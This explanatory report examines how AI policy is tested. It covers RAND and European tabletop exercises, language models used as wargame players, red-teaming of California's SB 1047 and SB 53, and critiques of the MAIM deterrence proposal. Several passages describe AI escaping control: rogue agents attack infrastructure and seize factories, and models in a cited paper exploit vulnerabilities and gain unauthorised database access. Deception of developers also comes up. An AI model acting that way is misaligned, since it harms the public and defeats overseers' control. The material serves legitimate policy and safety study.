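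Gruetzemacher and colleagues also became much more worried about war between countries racing for AI, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Their experience may have taught them something true, but a facilitator who has come to expect war may also rule in later games that a tense situation escalates, and then count that outcome as further evidence that war is likely.

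The players were also an unusual group. They tended to be young, educated and affluent, and most came through word of mouth among people interested in AI risk. All five conference games took place within the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Players from Europe and the United States felt less comfortable playing China than playing Western actors, and the facilitators doubt that confident players were more accurate. The finding that China usually behaved more predictably than the United States may therefore reflect how Western players imagine China more than how China would act.

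There was also no control group, such as the same game with different victory conditions or similar people discussing the same questions without a game, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the role-play from the effects of the rules and the players. The facilitators' impression that the game can greatly change players' beliefs has the same weakness, and they say a separate study will examine it with surveys and interviews.

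In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments could regulate frontier AI. Games that use it may come closer to testing actual proposals, but the study did not include them.

### RAND's four Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND's Day After exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

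In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants question an expert, discuss their options and make recommendations to the president. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

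Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The mix varied a lot between groups. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad range of participants because AI could affect so many parts of government, but that range makes it harder to know whether a recommendation reflects how experienced officials would act.

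In all four runs, the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was the work of terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks.

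These responses conflict, because the United States can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. The participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. In the second turn they wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

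The discussions also revealed gaps in US preparedness. Participants wanted a plan for identifying dangerous machines and shutting them down, but didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that own them. They thought the government would need to examine an unfamiliar AI quickly, and that most people who could do so worked for private companies. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. In one run, participants noticed that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to carry out the rest of their advice.

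This list shows what participants wanted after an hour or two with one scenario. It also partly reflects the interpretation of RAND's notetakers, who recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied. Nobody played China, the AI or a company that refused to shut down its robots, so no opponent could exploit weaknesses in the committee's recommendations. The second turn followed the same script whatever the participants had advised in the first.

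RAND has since used the format on a larger scale. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. In the scenario, several countries and other groups are also racing to obtain similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, whereas a plan for licensing models largely assumes that models should be restricted.

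### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on Day After exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. They had more direct experience of government than most of the American participants, though officials in a simulated Cabinet may still take more risks than ministers who have to face voters.

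The crisis concerns FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model whose developer the government has funded and publicly supported. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. If ministers act against the company, they have to admit a mistake and damage a firm they had treated as a national asset. They also cannot independently assess the model's risks and depend on what the developer chooses to tell them.

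In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use. The licensing plan has a similar weakness, because its office can put conditions on a developer that applies for a licence but can't recall a model that a foreign developer has already published.

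The officials had not agreed in advance when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they lost time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They couldn't decide which systems to protect first, because no agency had a basic assessment of how exposed those systems were. International negotiations were too slow to help. The officials wanted agreed thresholds, regular reviews of cyberdefences and independent technical experts. They also thought governments could use funding and purchasing contracts to get more information from developers.

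A reviewer can check a draft for an agreed threshold. If a national AI strategy promises an emergency response but doesn't define an emergency, its drafters can expect the same delay.

### Testing the framework as well as the people

Exercises like these let participants practise making decisions, but they do little to test the rules that govern AI. When a simulated cabinet responds badly, the organisers can't easily tell whether the law was inadequate, the officials didn't know it, or they chose poorly. When it responds well, clever players may have improvised to make up for a law that wouldn't have worked with ordinary officials.

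Smith and colleagues at RAND recognise part of this problem and suggest that later exercises could give participants either ready-made response plans to criticise or a capability that earlier groups had asked for, such as quick attribution of a cyberattack. Adding the capability could show whether it changes what people recommend. If a group that knows who carried out the attack still can't agree on a response, investment in attribution may be less valuable than the first four groups believed.

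Organisers could also run an experiment. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental wargames for studying how AI could influence decisions about nuclear weapons, because they produce evidence about how people behave. For the licensing plan, some groups could play under the draft law and others under existing law, with the same opening situation and the same goals for the developers. The facilitator would have to decide from the text of the law whether the office could order an inspection or refuse a licence. The drafters would have a problem to fix if developers moved abroad only under the draft law, but could stop worrying that the law drives them out if they moved just as often in both sets of games. Detecting a moderate difference would take many more than four games.

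### Does role-play show what people would really do?

Even a well-designed exercise is of limited use if players behave differently from the people they represent. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor who wrote widely on forecasting, tested this with real conflicts whose outcomes they knew, including a nurses' pay dispute and a corporate takeover bid. They disguised each conflict and gave participants a short list of decisions the parties might have made. Some participants predicted the outcome. Others took the roles of the parties and negotiated, and the researchers treated their decision as a forecast.

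The table combines results from Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) and two papers by Green and Armstrong, *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007) and *Role thinking* (2011). Random guessing would have been right about 28% of the time.

| Method | Number of conflicts | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices using unaided judgement | 6 | 28% |
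| Game theorists | 6 | 37% |
| Novices playing the roles | 6 | 64% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 8 | 32% |
| Experts imagining themselves in each role | 9 | 31% |
| Novices imagining themselves in each role | 9 | 33% |
| Novices playing the roles | 9 | 60% |

Experts who relied on their own judgement barely did better than chance. Imagining each party's point of view hardly helped either, but having different people act out the parties helped a great deal. Green and Armstrong argue this is because one person can't work out how several parties will respond to one another over many rounds, whereas role-players produce those responses as they interact.

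The result is a problem for checking scenarios, because a writer who asks what each actor would do next is imagining the roles, not playing them. The comparison isn't exact, since scenario writers have months to think and participants in the experiments had much less time. Still, the result is a good reason to have separate people play the main scenes of a scenario before the writer decides what happens.

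The experiments covered only six to nine conflicts, and a different selection might have favoured another method. Role-playing also took more people per forecast in the 2002 study, where 933 participants produced 158 forecasts, or about six people for each. Part of its advantage could come from having several people think about the problem together. A fairer test would compare role-players with groups of the same size who discuss the conflict without playing roles.

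Role-players were still wrong in four out of ten forecasts, closing less than half of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, even though they chose from a short list that contained the right answer. The players in Intelligence Rising had to invent their own actions, and their games covered about a decade of technological change that has no close precedent. An exercise on the licensing plan will be more reliable on a narrow question, such as whether a developer would apply, split its training run or move abroad, than on what the world looks like ten years later.

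### Language models as players

Experts are busy and expensive, so researchers have started to ask whether language models could replace them. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system in which AI, people or both can carry out each stage of a text-based wargame, from writing the scenario to analysing the result. One of its first demonstrations simulated a tabletop exercise about an AI incident. American intelligence officers have since used Snow Globe in games that give human players AI assistants, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025).

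*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' overall pattern of decisions was similar to the experts', but they differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion within a team, the team members agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

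That last finding is a serious problem for anyone testing a plan, because assigning roles is meant to make a hostile developer behave differently from a cooperative one. But companies have since replaced the models in the study with much more capable ones, which may follow a role better.

In a more recent exercise, the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an off-the-shelf AI played Russia in an Arctic crisis against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The organisers had the AI make one national decision per turn, which could include several actions. They also required it to weigh its goals against the risk of escalation and pressure from Russian institutions.

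The AI played a coherent opponent and put realistic pressure on the human team, combining economic coercion with ambiguous moves and operations that Russia could deny. But the National Security Institute found it weak at representing the psychology of leaders, Russia's strategic culture, friction between institutions and the volatile decisions that can stem from one person's character. Representing these is a large part of a role-player's job. In an exercise on a licensing law, an AI opponent might find many of the rational ways around the law but miss the possibility that a founder would move abroad because a regulator had insulted him.

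It is also easier to seem realistic to military experts than to meet Green and Armstrong's standard, which was whether role-players' decisions matched what actually happened. Researchers could test models the same way by having them play the parties in past disputes, though a model may recognise a famous dispute from its training data even in disguise. Using disputes that began after the model's training ended would reduce this risk.

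For now, models are most useful for the part of an exercise that people can't practically repeat many times. Drafters could have a model play the developer several hundred times, with and without a particular clause in the licensing law, and collect the different ways it tries to avoid a licence. The number of runs in which an evasion appears would measure how consistently the model behaves, but would be little guide to how often real companies would do the same. People who have worked for AI developers could then pick the most plausible evasions and try them against the licensing office in a live exercise.

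## California's SB 1047: reading a bill as a hostile enforcer would

One lawyer can look for ways to misuse a bill by reading its text, without the roomful of players a tabletop exercise needs. Neil Chilson did this in August 2024 with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in California that February. After vetoing the bill, the governor asked a group of experts for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator. Reviewers can therefore try Chilson's attacks on both SB 1047, written before the experts reported, and SB 53, written afterwards.

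### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone else cause one, and could not release it if the risk of this was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

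The bill defined four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model's cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little supervision and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity"

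The bill left the choice of safety measures largely to developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, stressed in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that companies would write their own protocols. But they had to take "reasonable care", and the attorney general could sue a company that didn't. Chilson focused on how an ambitious official would interpret such general terms.

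### Taking incentives as given

Chilson (2024) based the method in *Red Teaming AI Legislation* on public choice theory, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. The reviewer lists the people who would use or enforce the law, works out what each wants, and asks how the wording could help them get it. Scenario scrutiny also considers incentives, but its writer is trying to make the plan succeed, whereas Chilson imagines the person most likely to abuse the law.

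In Chilson's simplified account, legislators get credit for passing a law and then have little more to do with it. Enforcers build careers by winning cases against well-known companies, often without a judge's decision, because a company that believes it is innocent may still settle to avoid the cost of a trial. Chilson had seen this happen as chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a similarly broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices and settles the overwhelming majority of those cases. A settlement usually includes a consent order, which typically controls some of the company's conduct for 20 years.

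Chilson thought SB 1047, with its protocols, audits and incident reports, looked like an FTC consent order for a whole industry. The FTC imposes such an order on one company after an alleged violation, whereas the bill would have imposed similar duties on every large developer in advance.

He had also openly opposed the bill from the start and considered the beliefs behind it deeply misguided. By then he worked on AI policy at the Abundance Institute. His opposition made him the kind of sincere critic Nemeth recommends, but it also affected where he looked for problems, as it did with Team B. He mentioned several scenarios, including a company that uses the law to slow a competitor and an auditor who wants to keep a client happy, but the two he worked out in detail were both about overzealous officials.

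### A $400 million outage

In Chilson's main scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update that stops millions of Californian computers from starting, including those of airlines and a power company. The damage comes to $400 million, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage because her home dialysis machine fails. The security company had checked the update with a small firm's software, which relied partly on a large developer's AI model. An ambitious prosecutor would go after the large developer because it is the richest and best known.

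The damage is below the $500 million threshold, and a single injury is not mass casualties. But Chilson's prosecutor would turn to the fourth kind of critical harm and argue that $400 million is of "comparable severity" to $500 million.

A court would have good reasons to reject this reading. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items are weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and an accidental software error is none of these. The $500 million threshold would also serve little purpose if prosecutors could ignore it whenever the damage came fairly close. The bill raised that threshold with inflation, so at 3% annual inflation it would be about $580 million by 2030. The prosecutor would also have to show that the model contributed materially to the harm, although it had only missed somebody else's mistake.

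However, the bill told courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The prosecutor's argument is weak, but it might be enough to start an investigation, and Chilson's scenario requires little more than that.

Supporters had mostly addressed whether the attorney general would win in court, while Chilson worried that the company would settle before a court decided anything. In a discussion under *Guide to SB 1047* on LessWrong, one reader imagined the governor demanding that the attorney general shut down an AI model over political posts on X. Another replied that the attorney general probably wouldn't win, because the bill was very specific about weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damages. This reply left out the "comparable severity" clause.

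The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer had not taken reasonable care. Chilson expected the harm to be the main evidence, because a worse outcome makes it easier to claim that the developer was careless. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi had defended this part of the bill by pointing out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and doesn't require a company to prevent every harm. The bill told courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, whether the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The outcome was not on this list, although the bill called the listed considerations "relevant but not conclusive".

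A careful developer would therefore have had a good defence at trial, but it would also have given the state evidence to use against it. In its yearly statement, it had to assess the risk that following its protocol might not prevent a critical harm. After an accident, a prosecutor could quote an honest answer as proof that the company knew about the danger. Chilson compares this to the FTC's case against Facebook after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data from about 50 million profiles. Facebook was already under a consent order, so the FTC could search for procedural mistakes, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

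The prosecutor also had a simpler route, which Chilson did not explore. The attorney general could collect a penalty without proving a critical harm, as long as a violation of the bill had caused bodily harm to one person or harm to property. The prosecutor could therefore look for a broken promise in the developer's protocol and argue that breaking it led to the dialysis patient's injury. Proving that link would be difficult, but the prosecutor would avoid the dispute over "comparable severity". The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model, and the state could also seek damages.

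Chilson's objection is mostly about the scope of liability. Drafters could have addressed much of it by limiting the fourth category to deliberate attacks and crimes and by stating that an accident alone is not evidence of carelessness. The scenario doesn't show that liability itself is a bad idea, and Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) later argued in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* that correctly scoped liability is well suited to cases where the risks are uncertain.

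### An official who wants to stop AI

In the second scenario, nothing has gone wrong, but the people in charge of the state's Government Operations Agency want to stop companies from developing new models. An earlier version of the bill required a developer to certify a model's safety to a new regulator before training, and Chilson thought a hostile regulator could claim that no certification counted until the regulator had accepted it. The final bill only required developers to "transmit" their protocols. He thought hostile officials could still investigate every protocol as soon as it arrived, demand more information, and ask a court to halt development in the meantime. They could also issue guidance that no developer who takes reasonable care would release an open-source model.

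This combines the powers of two separate offices. Under the bill, only the attorney general could sue, and only a court could issue an order to stop. The agency could set compute thresholds and audit rules, but developers only had to "consider" its guidance. A pro-bill website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said developers could release any covered model as open source if they tested it and made a reasonable judgement about its risks. Chilson also worried that the thresholds had no clear limits. The agency could change the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the minimum cost at $100 million.

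A new Board of Frontier Models would have to approve the agency's rules and guidance. Its nine members would include people from industry and the open-source community, and the bill barred them from taking instructions from anyone. But the governor would appoint five of the nine, and whoever appointed a member could remove them at will. A governor who wanted to stop AI would have to replace some members and get the state senate to confirm the new ones. The scenario is therefore possible but less likely than Chilson suggests, and fixed terms for board members would have made it even less likely.

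The same official could do far more damage under the plan to license large training runs. If the law sets no deadline for decisions, the office can stop a developer by leaving its application unanswered. The drafters could make approval automatic after 60 days, but then an understaffed office might let a dangerous run through.

Someone playing a developer would have found a different kind of flaw, one that a reviewer looking only for excessive power would probably miss. The bill treated a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further, as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If the extra training used less compute but still cost more than $10 million, the result was a "derivative" of the original. Under a literal reading, a copy retrained for $1 million to remove its safeguards fell into neither category. The drafters almost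 certainly didn't intend this, and the original developer still had to test for the risks of such changes.

### What the amendments changed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* describe earlier versions of the bill, which included a new state body to oversee the largest models. Open-source developers feared being held responsible for what others did with their models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists three other common complaints, about liability, the shutdown requirement and identity checks on cloud computing customers.

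| Provision | Who objected | What the final bill said |
|---|---|---|
| A Frontier Model Division could set requirements for releasing a model | Chilson | A nine-member board approves the agency's audit rules, compute thresholds and guidance |
| The bill also covered models that performed similarly to the largest ones | Chilson | A model is covered only above both a compute threshold and a minimum cost |
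| Developers had to certify a model's safety before training | Chilson | Developers publish a protocol and send it to the attorney general |
| The state could seek penalties before any harm | Anthropic, an AI developer | Penalties require harm or an imminent risk, but courts can still order a developer to stop |
| Developers could face criminal penalties and had to pay fees | Chilson | The bill has neither |
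| Duties extended to models that others had modified | Open-source developers | Fine-tuning has a $10 million threshold, and the shutdown rule covers only models the developer controls |
| Cloud companies had to identify customers who could train a covered model | Critics of cloud regulation | The requirement stays |

A reviewer can separate repairs from concessions by asking whether anyone described a case where the old wording would go wrong, and whether the new wording prevents it. By this test, the second and third changes were repairs. The "similar performance" rule could have applied to a small company that found a cheap way to train a good model, and a regulator could have turned certification into a veto. The changes for open-source developers were also mostly repairs, since a developer can't shut down a model running on someone else's computer.

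Removing the fees looks more like a concession, because it made the bill cheaper for companies without fixing any provision that could misfire. Replacing the Frontier Model Division was partly cosmetic, since Chilson noted that many of its powers went to the new board. The change Anthropic wanted was both a repair and a concession. It protected companies from penalties over dangers that might never materialise, but a law against catastrophes also has to work before one happens. The final bill still let the attorney general seek a court order without waiting for harm, which was a reasonable compromise.

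Chilson's exercise can't have caused these amendments, because he published it when the text already seemed final. He complained that supporters had dismissed some earlier objections as fanciful before the amendments dealt with them. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that the amended bill was "light-touch" and that he had not conceded everything the industry wanted. Both houses passed the bill within days.

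### The veto and the expert report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because of how it chose which models to regulate, rather than how a hostile prosecutor might use it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted a policy based on evidence about where AI was heading.

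Newsom asked three academic leaders to provide that evidence: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had argued that the vetoed bill would stifle innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). But the group consulted more widely than the sponsors of Team B had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 reviewers of the draft, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophic risks, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of many such warnings. None is listed as affiliated with an AI developer.

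The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments through a five-question form, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, cited an index on which AI developers met an average of 37 of 100 transparency criteria in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. Companies were disclosing more without a law requiring it, but they still left out a great deal.

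Arnold and colleagues wanted the law to protect employees who report a danger to the public even if the company has broken no rule. They also wanted a capable body to keep updating which models the law covers, and they advised against shielding developers from ordinary lawsuits while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to control them.

The final report came out on 17 June. It took no position on any bill, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", and included a section on the comments received and the changes the group had made. Few of the other plans in these cases came with such a public response. Like Arnold and colleagues, the group suggested that whistleblower protections cover more than violations of the law, but this doesn't prove that the comment influenced the report.

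### What SB 53 took from the report

In July Wiener expanded his existing bill, SB 53, and said it drew on the group's recommendations. The committee's analysis shows how closely the final version followed them.

| The experts' advice | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|
| Companies should disclose how they assess and reduce risks | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
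| Outsiders should verify what companies claim | Companies disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but the independent audits planned from 2030 are gone |
| Whistleblower protection should cover more than broken laws | It covers serious dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks, not contractors |
| Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to | Developers must report serious incidents, and members of the public may |
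| Thresholds should not depend on a developer's general size | The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| The state should be able to update its thresholds | A state department recommends changes, and the legislature decides |

Politics explains most of the differences. The committee reported that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they had weakened it after industry lobbying. Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

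The amendments are dated 5 September 2025. The committee heard the bill on 11 September and warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Outsiders had less than a week to examine wording that weakened principles the experts had spent months on. Business groups also argued against the bill by quoting the warning in the experts' report that small companies can build dangerous models too. The revenue threshold made SB 53 even more focused on big companies than SB 1047, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models.

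### The same attacks on the new law

Chilson's prosecutor could do much less with SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control. There is no "comparable severity" clause, so the $400 million outage wouldn't qualify. The law also doesn't require reasonable care, so the prosecutor could ask whether a large developer had published its framework, followed it, reported incidents and told the truth about them, but not whether the framework was good enough.

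The amendment would also give an official who wanted to stop AI fewer options, because no agency can change the law's scope by itself. Arnold and colleagues would probably see this limit on agencies as a weakness, since a legislature may be slow to update a threshold that new training methods have made obsolete.

Companies can evade SB 53 more easily than officials can abuse it. A developer risks a penalty each time it violates its own framework, so it can reduce that risk by writing a vague one with few specific promises. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Without audits, the state has to rely mostly on what companies and their employees tell it.

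Those employees may not tell it much. Winshell, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reported that late amendments had narrowed who could claim protection. For example, an outside tester who discovers that a model is dangerous isn't covered, because the tester is a contractor.

Consulting experts beforehand helped produce a law that the governor would sign and that officials would find hard to abuse. It is less clear that the law is better at preventing disasters, because legislators removed several of the checks that would have helped. Much of the narrowing also came from the negotiations afterwards, so the experts were only partly responsible for making the law harder to abuse.

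### Experience since 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* noted that the state's emergency office had not yet released its official incident-reporting system, though it had published contact details for reports. In February, Wiener told Broadband Breakfast that it was too early to judge the law and predicted that audits might return under the next governor (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI.

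*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the most detailed assessment so far, calls SB 53 a critical first step but says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure that it hears enough about serious incidents. The paper is not fully independent. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who co-led that report and has since joined Anthropic, contributed to the paper too. Its criticism is therefore more persuasive than its praise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, had already pointed out that the law gives officials no emergency powers if they learn that a catastrophe is about to happen.

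Ziosi and colleagues also report that AI models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 may not require a developer to report such a break-in. A late amendment limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, so losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, a developer would have to report the break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any unrequested model behaviour that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

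## Superintelligence Strategy: a deterrence proposal criticised in public

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the great powers stop one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Defence analysts, AI safety researchers and bloggers criticised the idea in public for six months before Hendrycks co-wrote a detailed reply. California's legislators could amend SB 1047 when critics found a flaw in it, but only a strategy paper's authors can correct it, and nobody can make them reply to critics.

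Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI developers. The critics concentrated on deterrence, but "Superintelligence Strategy" also called for governments to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies.

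### The argument as seven premises

Hendrycks and his co-authors named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first secretly degrade its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb its data centres. This threat is meant to deter states from trying.

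Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reduced the argument to four claims. Both work with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. With the practical conditions added, the argument has seven premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rivals can see a dangerous project in time to act.
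3. Both sides know roughly what kind of project would provoke sabotage.
4. Sabotage would stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.
5. Rivals would risk a war to carry out the sabotage, and the state behind the project believes this.
6. That state would rather hold back than have its project attacked.
7. The threats make war less likely than it would otherwise be.

If true, the first six support the prediction that no state will try to dominate the others through AI. The seventh supports a recommendation that governments keep their AI projects open to attack so that the threats continue to work. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the two, and someone defending it in the comments under their article admitted that this "could have been clearer". Delaney later stated the two conclusions separately in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. A reader can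 accept one without the other, for example by expecting countries to sabotage each other's AI but thinking they should try hard to avoid it.

### What the winner would gain

Wildeford and Delaney doubted the first premise. They thought progress might stay gradual and estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States. China could also steal an American model, since a trained model is a file that spies can copy. And a country that lost the race might still protect its nuclear weapons well enough to deter an attack.

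In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their argument relied on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. A country that started one a few months before its rival could turn that short lead into a huge advantage in ability. This is a good answer because deterrence only requires governments to fear such a leap, whether or not it would happen.

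Hendrycks and Khoja replied that many American security analysts already know these arguments, that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert, and that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is ordinary work for intelligence agencies. The agencies will therefore probably be ready. But a president or party leader would still have to be convinced enough to start a conflict over a computer program, and the reply offers little evidence on whether one would be.

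### Seeing a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold criticised the second premise in an AI Frontiers article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argued that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledged.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains some of the difficulty. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. Its governance team pointed out that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that they can improve a model considerably after its initial training. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, while an office that licenses training runs could at least demand the company's records.

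According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state that threatens sabotage gains the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI called this circular, because a state must know about a dangerous project to threaten it, and it needs the inspections to know. MIRI thought a state could get around this by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

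Hendrycks and Khoja did not address the circularity directly, but they claimed that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax. If so, ordinary spying could provide the first evidence, which would solve the problem for now. But a company that expects sabotage has a reason to improve its security. They also argued that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That's true, but MAIM depends on good visibility, so Arnold's objection still stands.

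### Where the red line lies

A red line is the point at which a state would respond. "Superintelligence Strategy" left open where it should be. The paper divided the problems of managing AI into "tame" technical ones and "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution. It classed preparing cyberattacks on data centres as tame and defining the thresholds for escalation as wicked. In a post on X soon after publication, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line.

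Critics doubted that anyone could tell when a country had crossed this line. Companies already use AI to help with research, and its share of the work will probably grow smoothly. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, compared this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI also thought the line came too late, because a country may be very close to a decisive weapon by the time AI systems can do research alone.

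Hendrycks and Khoja answered that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat. Courts also apply vague terms such as "reasonable". These examples show that people can respect a vague limit, but they don't solve the problem of gradual change, because a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid is sudden and obvious to everyone.

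The two sides disagree about how quickly a recursion would happen. MIRI thought it might be too fast to identify and stop, while Hendrycks and Khoja cited projections of months to years. Even the slower pace could leave little time to respond. If a recursion took three months and foreign spies needed ten weeks to confirm it, their leaders would have about three weeks to choose a response.

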